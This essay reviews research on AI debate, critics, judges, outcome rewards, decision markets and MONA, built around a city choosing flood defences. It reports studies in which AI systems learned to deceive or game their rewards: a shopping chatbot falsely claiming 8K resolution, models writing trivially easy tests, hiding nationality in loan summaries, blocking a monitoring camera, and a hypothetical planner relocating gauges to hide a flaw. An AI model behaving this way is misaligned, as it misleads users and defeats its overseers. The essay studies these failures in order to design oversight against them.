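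Researchers tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In three, adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points. Judges mainly became less likely to approve wrong answers and rejected few additional right ones. For programming problems, a second unopposed adviser did not provide the same benefit as a critic.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the first three pairings and failed in these two:

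- The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
- The judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check, rather than as testimony to summarise.

One of the judges that gained nothing did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in 16–31% with a critic present. Councillors might likewise stop reading the plans closely once they knew that someone else had reviewed them.

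A hypothetical example shows how the two conditions are related. Suppose the judge and the critic are each right about 70% of plans, and their errors are independent. They will both be right 49% of the time, both be wrong 9% of the time, and disagree the other 42%. If the judge can't tell who is right when they disagree and picks at random, its accuracy stays at 70%. But if it can check the disputed point and correctly resolve 80% of disagreements, its accuracy rises to about 83%. So a judge that can check disputed points can benefit even from a critic no more accurate than itself. The experiments can't confirm this, because both conditions failed in the same two pairings.

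Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals at least 94% of the time. Rebuttals did help the weakened judge in Kenton's experiment, perhaps because training had taught that critic to bluff. Elasky's critics had no reward for winning and were free to agree with the proposer. Rebuttals may therefore matter more when the critic is a rival who is rewarded for winning.

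### Debates before human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people in five conditions. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, then chose again after hearing from one or more AI systems. In the main debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements. In consultancy, a single copy defended one statement, which might be the false one, and answered the participant's questions.

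Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant increase, but did not really change with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than the total of 507 people suggests. The percentages fit groups of about 92 people for debate and about 80 for consultancy. The final scores of such small groups could easily differ by nine points through chance. The debate group also began below 50%, so if the debate had only confused people into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. Their final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing.

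Another group read debates and then discussed them with other people. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined people from the two groups, about 61% had chosen correctly after reading a debate. Guessing would rarely produce that result in a sample of around 220 people, so the combined data are better evidence that people learned something.

Repeating the experiment with AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. The AI judges probably had most of the facts already, so the debaters could add little.

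Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) also studied people with strong prior views in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Their participants gained less from debate than those in Carro's study, but also started out more accurate.

### Whether a panel judges better

Carro and colleagues also compared ways for panels of human judges to decide. With a majority vote of the judges' separate answers, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With more weight given to confident judges' votes, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not help, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

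Discussion sometimes made panels of AI judges worse. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and switched to the right one 27.8% of the time. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the benefit might not have come from using different models. Larger panels were no more accurate than smaller ones.

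This suggests that councillors should record their votes privately before discussing the plans. Giving more weight to confident councillors is riskier. People in the experiment who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, but nobody had yet learned that sounding sure would give them more influence.

### Rhetoric inside a debate

Opposition doesn't remove the advantage of persuasive writing. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people one debate each about a detective story. One AI debater accused the true culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both used the same evidence and had instructions not to invent any. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's argument to use one of four techniques:

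- anchoring, which relies on people giving too much weight to what they hear first
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- technical or legal jargon
- extra length

On average, these changes moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would otherwise have won half the time would win about 59% of the time. The techniques worked for true and false accusations alike. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so a council can't learn from the study which technique to watch for.

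The researchers also selected the debates for their effect. Six AI models judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. They rewrote each debate that failed until it passed. An average attempt at these techniques might therefore move people less. But training on wins would select arguments in a similar way, so the higher figure may be closer to what a trained proposer would achieve.

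People in this study were not very good at finding the culprit. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% when that debater spoke second, which means they sided with the first speaker 59% of the time even when that speaker was wrong. The stories were probably difficult, because the researchers chose as the second suspect the innocent person whom earlier readers had most often mistaken for the culprit. The study used only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every version of a given story, so the preference for the first speaker may partly reflect the stories.

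Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side that used a technique. These participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them, but Liu and colleagues asked about it after the verdict, and people who had already rejected an argument may have been more willing to call it biased. Participants who explained their verdict by referring to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. A council might benefit from asking its members what evidence supports their choice, although this comparison can't show that asking would help.

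### Questions without a known answer

Debaters may also adapt to what they think the judge wants. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which four AI models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The researchers asked each model for its view several times, in different words, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. They then described to each model a judge likely to disagree with it and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own.

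The AI debaters were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given earlier. This gives some support to the hope that honest debaters have an advantage, but the judge was another AI model, and the questions were matters of opinion, which had no correct answers to check its verdicts against. When a different AI model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as better written.

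If proposers learn that a council dislikes taxes, they might all offer cheap plans, leaving nobody to argue for an expensive one that is worth the money. The council could prevent this by assigning one proposer to argue for an unpopular plan, as long as it remembers that the proposer may be less persuasive when arguing for a plan it wouldn't have chosen.

Speaking order could also bias the council. The AI judge in this study favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns, while the people in Liu's study favoured the first. The council would guard against both biases by having proposers submit their criticisms at the same time and varying the order in which each councillor reads them.

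### Why the results differ

The results are fairly consistent with the idea that critiques help mainly by giving the judge checkable facts that the judge lacks. Debaters with access to a hidden story could provide such facts, and so could critics who understood a program better than the judge did. Carro's human participants knew little about the topics, so they had more to learn than the AI judges. In Liu's mysteries, both sides used the same evidence and disagreed about what it meant, and people did little better than guessing. However, this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the studies differ in many other ways.

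For the flood plans, it suggests that a critic could help the councillors a lot in judging the barrier's upkeep, because they can turn to the page that mentions the cost. The critic could help them much less in judging whether the farmers will sell, because there it can offer only another forecast.

These experiments leave out much of what makes flood plans hard to judge. The judge mostly has to decide whether one answer is correct, or which of two statements is true, and the researchers know the answer. The best flood plan depends on future storms and prices, and on how much people value farmland, money and safety, so two councillors could understand both plans perfectly and still disagree about which is better.

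The critics in the training experiments also had no solutions of their own to defend. Kenton and colleagues did run a preliminary test in which the judge chose the better of two solutions. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, although the researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing. Neither solution came with a criticism of the other, so the test doesn't show whether mutual criticism would have prevented this. But it gives a council reason to doubt that comparison alone will reveal which plan is better.

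### Testing critiques of rival plans

Experimenters could use the simulated city to test critiques where values and forecasts matter. They would run each plan through many possible futures and record the average cost, flood damage and loss of farmland. Before reading anything, each judge would say how much money they think a hectare of farmland is worth and how much they would pay to prevent a given amount of damage. The better plan for that judge would be the one with the better average result by those standards, so two judges could correctly choose different plans.

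Each judge would then choose between two plans after reading one of the following:

1. the plans alone, with extra detail to make them as long as the material in the other groups
2. the plans and an independent critic's comments on both
3. the plans and each proposer's criticism of the other
4. the plans, the proposers' criticisms and a short reply from each

The experimenters would plant different flaws in different plans. Some would be facts the judge could look up, such as an upkeep cost in an appendix. Others would be doubtful forecasts, such as that the farmers will be willing to sell, or effects that some judges care about and others don't, such as the loss of a meadow. A few pairs of plans would have no serious flaws, so that the experimenters could measure how often criticism turns judges against a sound plan.

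The main measure would be how often judges chose the plan that was better by their own standards. With one choice per judge, the experimenters would need about 350 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%. They should also ask the judges for their standards again at the end, because a critic might persuade someone that farmland matters more than they had thought, which should not automatically count as a mistake.

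If critiques work mainly by supplying facts that judges can check, they should help most with the upkeep cost and least with the farmers. If the third group chose as well as the second, the city could rely on rivals instead of paying for an independent critic. If the third group rejected sound plans more often but the fourth did not, the city could still use rivals as long as each had a chance to reply.

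The experimenters should then train the proposers on the judges' choices and repeat the test with new judges. The critic in Kenton's experiment often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, so a test with untrained rivals could make their criticism look more honest than it would be after a few years of contests.

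## Rewarding proposers for results instead of selection

In the contests described so far, a proposer earns its reward when the council chooses its plan. Developers could instead wait until the city has built the flood defence and base the reward on how well it works. The barrier's upkeep would then count against its proposer even if the council had overlooked it. A similar approach helps with simpler tasks. Wen and colleagues' models misled judges much less when the reward depended on correct answers.

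An outcome reward can still give a proposer an incentive to win. Suppose a proposer receives the true value of its plan if the city builds it and nothing otherwise. The barrier's proposer then gets 50 if it hides the upkeep and wins, and 0 if it discloses the upkeep and loses. It now has a reason to improve the barrier, but still no reason to let the embankments win.

### Ratings before and after the work

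Outcome rewards would matter little if judges could already tell which plans would work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested whether experts can make that judgment about research ideas. They used ideas written by experts and by an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which reviewers in an earlier study had rated before anyone carried them out. Then 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending 103 hours on average, and 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

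| Average rating (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Ratings fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on all four measures. The human ideas scored higher on every measure in the later ratings, but with only 43 ideas, those differences could be due to chance. For individual ideas, early and later ratings were weakly correlated in most cases, and the correlation was moderately negative for excitement about AI ideas.

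The optimizer's curse may explain part of the drop. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI agent started from 4,000 seed ideas per topic and ranked candidates in a tournament. If the ranking model and human reviewers favored the same superficial features, the winners would tend to be ideas that both overrated. The later ratings are also opinions, though reviewers could look at experimental results instead of guessing at them.

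Getting these results was expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per idea before computing costs. Training a proposer this way could take thousands of ideas.

### Showing the judge likely consequences

Developers can simulate results instead of waiting for real ones, and show them to the judge before asking for a rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot knew the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A typical customer wanted a television with 8K resolution.

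Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, played the customers during training. The customer rated the chatbot right after deciding what to buy in one version, and only after learning whether the product met the requirement in the other. Liang and colleagues separately scored each purchase for its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, an unsuitable product scored −1, and a suitable product scored the lowest price that would have met the requirement divided by the price the customer paid.

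When customers rated the chatbot immediately, their ratings rose during training but true utility fell below zero, so they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When customers rated it with hindsight, both ratings and true utility rose.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people.

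| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that people could tell little from the conversation alone. They rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought.

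The method works because the chatbot's claims don't affect whether the television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator would remove the incentive to raise false hopes, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. A council would have to keep its simulator's errors similarly independent of the proposer's claims. If the simulator took the upkeep cost from the barrier's plan, an AI that understated upkeep would improve the simulated result as well as the plan's appeal. The shop's simulator could also look up each product's features in a table, but no table shows whether the farmers will sell their land.

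Simulation does have one advantage over waiting for real results. The council can simulate every plan, including the ones it rejects.

### Plans that nobody carries out

A city that builds the barrier never learns what the embankments would have cost. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that nobody can check a forecast about an option the decision-maker rejected, and that this can distort advice even when the adviser is paid only for accuracy.

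Suppose an adviser knows that Plan A has a 0.6 chance of success and Plan B has a 0.1 chance. The council will choose whichever plan the adviser rates higher, then deduct the squared error of the forecast for that plan from the adviser's pay. If the true chance is p and the adviser says q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second part is zero for an honest forecast, but the first part is still 0.24 for Plan A and 0.09 for Plan B, because a likely failure is easier to predict than a result that could go either way. The adviser therefore does better by claiming that Plan A has a 0.05 chance. The council then picks Plan B, for which the adviser's forecast is honest, and nobody tests the lie about Plan A. The city's chance of success falls from 60% to 10%.

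*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring formula that treats all actions alike can solve this problem for a single adviser if the principal always takes the action that looks best.

### Ways to get honest forecasts

The council could choose at random, taking the higher-rated plan 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time, and divide the adviser's penalty by the probability of the choice it made. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains that this scaling makes the expected score independent of those probabilities. Here, the expected penalty becomes the sum of the errors for both plans. An honest adviser's expected penalty is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, while that of an adviser that gives Plan A a 0.05 chance is about 0.63, so the lie no longer helps.

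This method requires the council to actually build the worse plan one time in twenty. On average, that lowers the chance of success by only 2.5 percentage points, but a city that builds one flood defence in fifty years might get the worse plan. Councillors would also want to ignore the draw if it picked the worse plan. Because every plan on the list needs some chance of selection, the council would have to remove any dangerous plan before the draw. The method seems more practical for travel itineraries.

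*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, a later article by several of the same researchers, found that a decision-maker can often avoid the lottery by asking one expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast for every action.

In Hudson's alternative, two advisers compete by forecasting both plans. Each adviser's score is its own accuracy minus the other's, and the council judges each plan by the more favourable forecast it receives. If one adviser gives Plan A a 0.05 chance of success and the other honestly says 0.6, the council still picks Plan A, and the dishonest adviser expects to lose by about 0.30. If one adviser falsely gives Plan B a 0.9 chance, the council picks Plan B, and that adviser expects to lose by 0.64 to an honest rival. An easily predicted plan helps both advisers equally, so neither gains by steering the council towards it.

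This is one of the more hopeful results for competing AI systems, but it applies to advisers that care only about their accuracy scores. If they were also rewarded for getting their own plans built, they might accept a poor score to win. A council using Hudson's method should therefore take its forecasts from systems that have no plan in the contest.

It could also ask about events that don't depend on what it builds. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes scoring recommendations against an outside outcome, which works whether or not the decision-maker follows the advice. All the proposers, including the losers, could be asked to forecast next winter's highest river level and the price of steel. Their answers would show who forecasts well, but wouldn't expose an unusual error about the barrier's gates.

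### Paying a share of the value

An adviser who owns part of the result has a reason to recommend the best plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study payments that encourage an expert both to recommend the best action and to forecast its result honestly. For example, suppose the adviser says that the recommended plan has a chance f of success, and the council pays

f × result − f²/2

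where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is like letting the adviser buy f shares in the project for a price of f²/2. An honest adviser expects 0.18 from recommending Plan A and 0.005 from recommending Plan B. Claiming that Plan A has a 0.9 chance would reduce the expected payment to 0.135, so exaggeration doesn't help either.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, apart from the recommendation itself, such a payment can strictly encourage honesty only about how valuable the recommended action will be on average. The council would get an honest estimate of the average but no firm reason to trust the adviser's account of the worst case, which may matter most for a flood barrier.

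With several proposers, the council could give each one a tenth of the value of whatever the city builds. The barrier's proposer would then get 5 if the barrier won and 6 if the embankments did, so it would disclose the barrier's upkeep without being asked. But a proposer that did no work would earn as much as the one that wrote the winning plan. In training, it would be hard to tell which proposer's behaviour deserved the reward.

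Another arrangement rewards only the winner. Each proposer states what its plan is worth, the council picks the plan with the highest claim, and the winner later receives its plan's true value minus the second-highest claim. Suppose the barrier is worth 50 points and the embankments are worth 60, which their proposer claims honestly. If the barrier's proposer claims 70, it wins the contest but receives 50 − 60 = −10, a loss of 10 points. If it honestly claims 50, it loses the contest but no points, and the embankments' proposer earns 60 − 50 = 10. Each proposer does best by being honest whatever its rivals claim, but only if it knows what its plan is worth and the city can eventually measure that value.

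### Decision markets

In a decision market, people bet on how each option would turn out, and the decision-maker picks the one with the best odds. *Using betting markets to make decisions* illustrates this with chess. Before each turn, traders bet on which move is most likely to lead to a win. The player makes the favourite move, and everyone who bet on a different move gets their money back.

The economist Robin Hanson, who doubted Christiano's fears about agency failures, has long argued that governments should use such markets. The markets would let people with private knowledge profit by improving the forecast. A trader who knew about the barrier's upkeep could bet against the barrier without having to persuade the council in a debate.

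However, the refunds bring back the missing-outcome problem. Somebody who wants the barrier can bet against the embankments until their price falls below the barrier's. If the council then builds the barrier, the market refunds those bets, so the manipulation costs nothing. Other traders can bet on the embankments at the low price, but they profit only if the embankments' price rises above the barrier's again.

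Critics also object that a price can reflect the circumstances in which the council would choose a plan. Suppose firm and soft soil are equally likely, the barrier is worth 70 on firm soil and 30 on soft soil, and the embankments are worth 60 on either. Traders expect the council to survey the soil and build the barrier only if the soil is firm, so they value the barrier, if built, at 70. A council that saw this price, skipped the survey and built the barrier would get 50 on average, less than the 60 it would get from the embankments.

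A defender can reply that traders who expected the council to follow the prices without a survey would have valued the barrier at 50. That seems right, so the objection is strongest when the council knows, or will soon learn, something the traders don't. To use a decision market, a council would have to publish what it knew and announce in advance how it would decide.

Random choice would give traders a reason to care about every option, but it has the drawback already described. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) try to avoid random choice by scoring forecasts against a substitute for the real outcome, such as the decision-maker's own information. In their simulation, agents trained this way performed about as well as a statistical model that had all the agents' information. The council may not have a good substitute, though,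 if it is asking for help because it knows little about barriers.

### Deposits that false claims forfeit

A deposit ties part of the reward to whether a claim is true instead of whether a plan succeeds. In *Horus* (Shi and Joo, 2025), the system that wins a task puts down a deposit, does the work and submits the result with evidence. Others then have a limited time to challenge the result. If a verifier upholds the challenge, the system loses its deposit and the challenger gets a reward. Anyone can challenge the verifier's ruling in the same way.

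A challenge is worth making when

deposit > cost of the challenge / probability of an error

If checking the barrier's upkeep figure costs £20,000 and a rival thinks the figure has a 10% chance of being wrong, the proposer's deposit must exceed £200,000 to make checking worthwhile for the rival. If the rival must also put down £50,000, which it forfeits if the challenge fails, its expected cost rises by £45,000 and the proposer's deposit must exceed £650,000.

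Shi and Joo argue that honest work is an equilibrium under these rules. But if every proposer were honest, the probability of an error would be close to zero, and nobody would pay to check. A proposer could then get away with a false figure. Shi and Joo suggest paying some challengers to investigate even when it isn't profitable, which would help. Their paper proposes a system but reports no experiments.

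Like penalties for false attacks, deposits work only if somebody can prove the error soon enough and at a reasonable cost. If a claim is about upkeep forty years from now, the city would have to keep the deposit for decades or return it before anyone knew whether the claim was right. Deposits have an advantage over ordinary outcome rewards because they can also cover checkable claims in losing plans.

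### The case against outcome rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that developers may sometimes want to keep outcomes out of the reward. An outcome reward encourages anything that produces a good measured result, including strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues are especially worried about multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI must combine at least two steps to get an undeserved reward.

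Suppose developers reward a planning system for low recorded flood damage. The system might first recommend moving the river gauges, with a plausible explanation, and later recommend a cheaper wall that leaks where the gauges no longer measure. An engineer could reasonably approve each recommendation without noticing that the first hides the flaw in the second. If the combination earned a high reward, training would make the system more likely to recommend it again.

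In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system gets credit for an action's immediate reward plus the rewards that follow it:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Under Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the system gets credit only for

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer bases this approval on how useful the action seems for the future, without seeing what happens next. Moving the gauges earns approval only if the overseer can see a good reason for it. A system might still predict that moving the gauges would help it cheat later, but training wouldn't reward it for acting on that prediction.

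Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same sources of reward for both:

- **Programming.** A language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned a reward for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. With MONA it earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests.
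- **Loan decisions.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would improve its score. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.
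- **A grid game.** An agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. With MONA it pushed in one.

The researchers designed these settings to make cheating possible and rewarding. They also told the programming model to start out as a bad programmer, so that training could improve it. In a follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, they report that neither method led to cheating in early versions of the programming task, because the model rarely tried it. Experiments in a separate auction setting were inconclusive. The results are therefore good evidence that MONA can prevent this kind of cheating, but they don't show how often outcome rewards would cause it.

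There is still little independent evidence. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed the contrast in the grid game using data the original researchers released. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples to recognise good behaviour. The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

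That agent may have avoided cheating only because it had learned very little. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. Longer training could have improved its performance or brought the cheating back.

### Whether hindsight brings the problem back

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a form of hindsight in the loan task, basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made a decision from the rewritten application. The cheating returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decision. They see this as a reason to avoid the kind of feedback that Liang and colleagues recommend.

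The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments measured success differently. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, customers learned whether a product did what they wanted, so the chatbot could do well only by helping them. The loan score rewarded the use of nationality, which the researchers did not want, so feedback from that score encouraged the model to find a way to use it. Hindsight can correct a judge's mistaken forecast, but not a measure of success that leaves something out. If the council measures only construction cost and flood damage, simulating those outcomes won't protect the farmers.

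Decision markets could have the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders in the loan example might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and push up the price. An overseer who relied on that price would reward the cheating without understanding it.

MONA has its own drawback. A system trained with it learns to use only strategies that seem good to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, that top players at first took for a blunder. Training with MONA would probably never have produced that move. For a city, the equivalent might be an unusual flood defence that works better than anything its engineers would approve. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to study MONA before much more capable systems made it necessary, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

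MONA also leaves a system with an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve the problem of chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. A proposer that writes a single document is in much the same position as those chatbots. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, but a fifty-year flood plan is probably far too large. A council could approve the survey, the design and each stage of construction separately, but it would still have to choose the first step.

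### Delay, luck and measurement

If the barrier's fault appears in its fifteenth year, the model that proposed the barrier will probably have gone out of use long before. Developers could use the result to train a later model, but they would already have had to train many generations without it. They might train proposers on quick tasks, such as small repairs, and hope that the good habits carry over to large projects, but nobody could confirm this until those projects were finished.

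Partial results can arrive sooner than final ones. *ProCredit* (2026) notes that a final outcome reward gives the same score to an attempt that nearly succeeded and one that achieved nothing. Its method reruns the success tests after every step and rewards the system for each newly passed test. A city could similarly check whether the soil survey, the foundations and the first year's upkeep matched the plan. But proposers would then have a reason to move costs and risks past the last check.

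Luck is a smaller problem when there are many results. Suppose one proposer's projects finish within budget 80% of the time and another's 60% of the time. A buyer would need about 80 finished projects from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a hundred cities each built one flood defence every fifty years and shared their records, they would take about eighty years to collect those 160 results.

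Performance records work better for results that buyers can check often. Andreyanov and colleagues found a large rise in compliance, which is encouraging evidence for tying future contracts to past performance, but the compliance was with safety standards, which an auditor can inspect during the work. A record also matters only to a supplier that expects more contracts, and an AI proposer cares about future contracts only if its training has given it a reason to.

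The city also has to protect the measurements, because a proposer that chooses where the gauges go or who inspects the wall can influence its own reward. The council should settle these details before it asks for plans, and have separate systems or people report the results. It would also need to fix the budget it uses to measure success, because renegotiating the budget after the award could hide an overrun.

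### What each kind of reward encourages

| Reward depends on | What a proposer can gain from, besides a better plan | Where it seems most suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the work | Impressing the judge | Plans that the judge can check |
| Results of its own plan, if chosen | Impressing the judge, then distorting the measurements | Quick tasks with reliable measurements |
| A share of the results, whoever wins | Leaving the work to others, or distorting the measurements | Small groups whose work developers can observe |
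| Approval after a simulation | Exploiting errors in the simulator | Problems with good independent data |
| An overseer's foresight at each step, as in MONA | Impressing the overseer at each step | Long tasks made of steps that people can judge |

A mixture can reduce one problem without making another much worse, but only if cheating isn't too easy. In the ten-hour example, an hour spent on substance added 3 points of true value and 2 of approval, while an hour on presentation added 3 points of approval but no true value. Suppose a proposer can also spend an hour distorting the measurements, which adds 6 points to the measured result but no true value or approval. The table shows the reward for each use of an hour.

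| Weight on approval | Weight on measured result | Substance | Presentation | Distorting the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The proposer does best by spending the hour on substance when approval has between 60% and 75% of the weight. If distorting the measurements added 10 points instead of 6, no weighting would make substance the best choice. A developer would then have to protect the measurements before adjusting the weights.

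Experiments on other tasks also show that the details of a mixture matter. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found the usual over-optimisation when the reward came only from a model of people's preferences, even with training on whole conversations instead of single replies.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) added a judge's ratings of each step to an outcome reward for AI systems that edit video. When the weight on the ratings was fixed, the systems often kept gathering evidence without finishing. The researchers had to cut off 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% under the outcome reward alone. Gradually reducing the weight to zero prevented this and improved results on the task where outcome reward alone had helped least. A developer of flood planners can't simply copy this method, because the final stage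 of training would depend entirely on outcomes that take decades to arrive.

Training can also use early ratings without changing which behaviour earns the most in the end. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) compared several rewards for systems that choose what information to gather. Rewarding only immediate progress made them short-sighted. They planned ahead when rewarded for the outcome, and also when the researchers added early rewards designed to leave the best overall strategy unchanged.

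A council could do this by treating the reward for approval as an advance. The barrier's proposer would receive 70 when the council chose its plan, then lose 20 once the upkeep became clear, leaving it with the 50 that the barrier was worth. If the council had chosen the embankments instead, their proposer would have received 60 and kept it. But a developer who trains on the advance alone, before the deduction arrives, is still rewarding approval.
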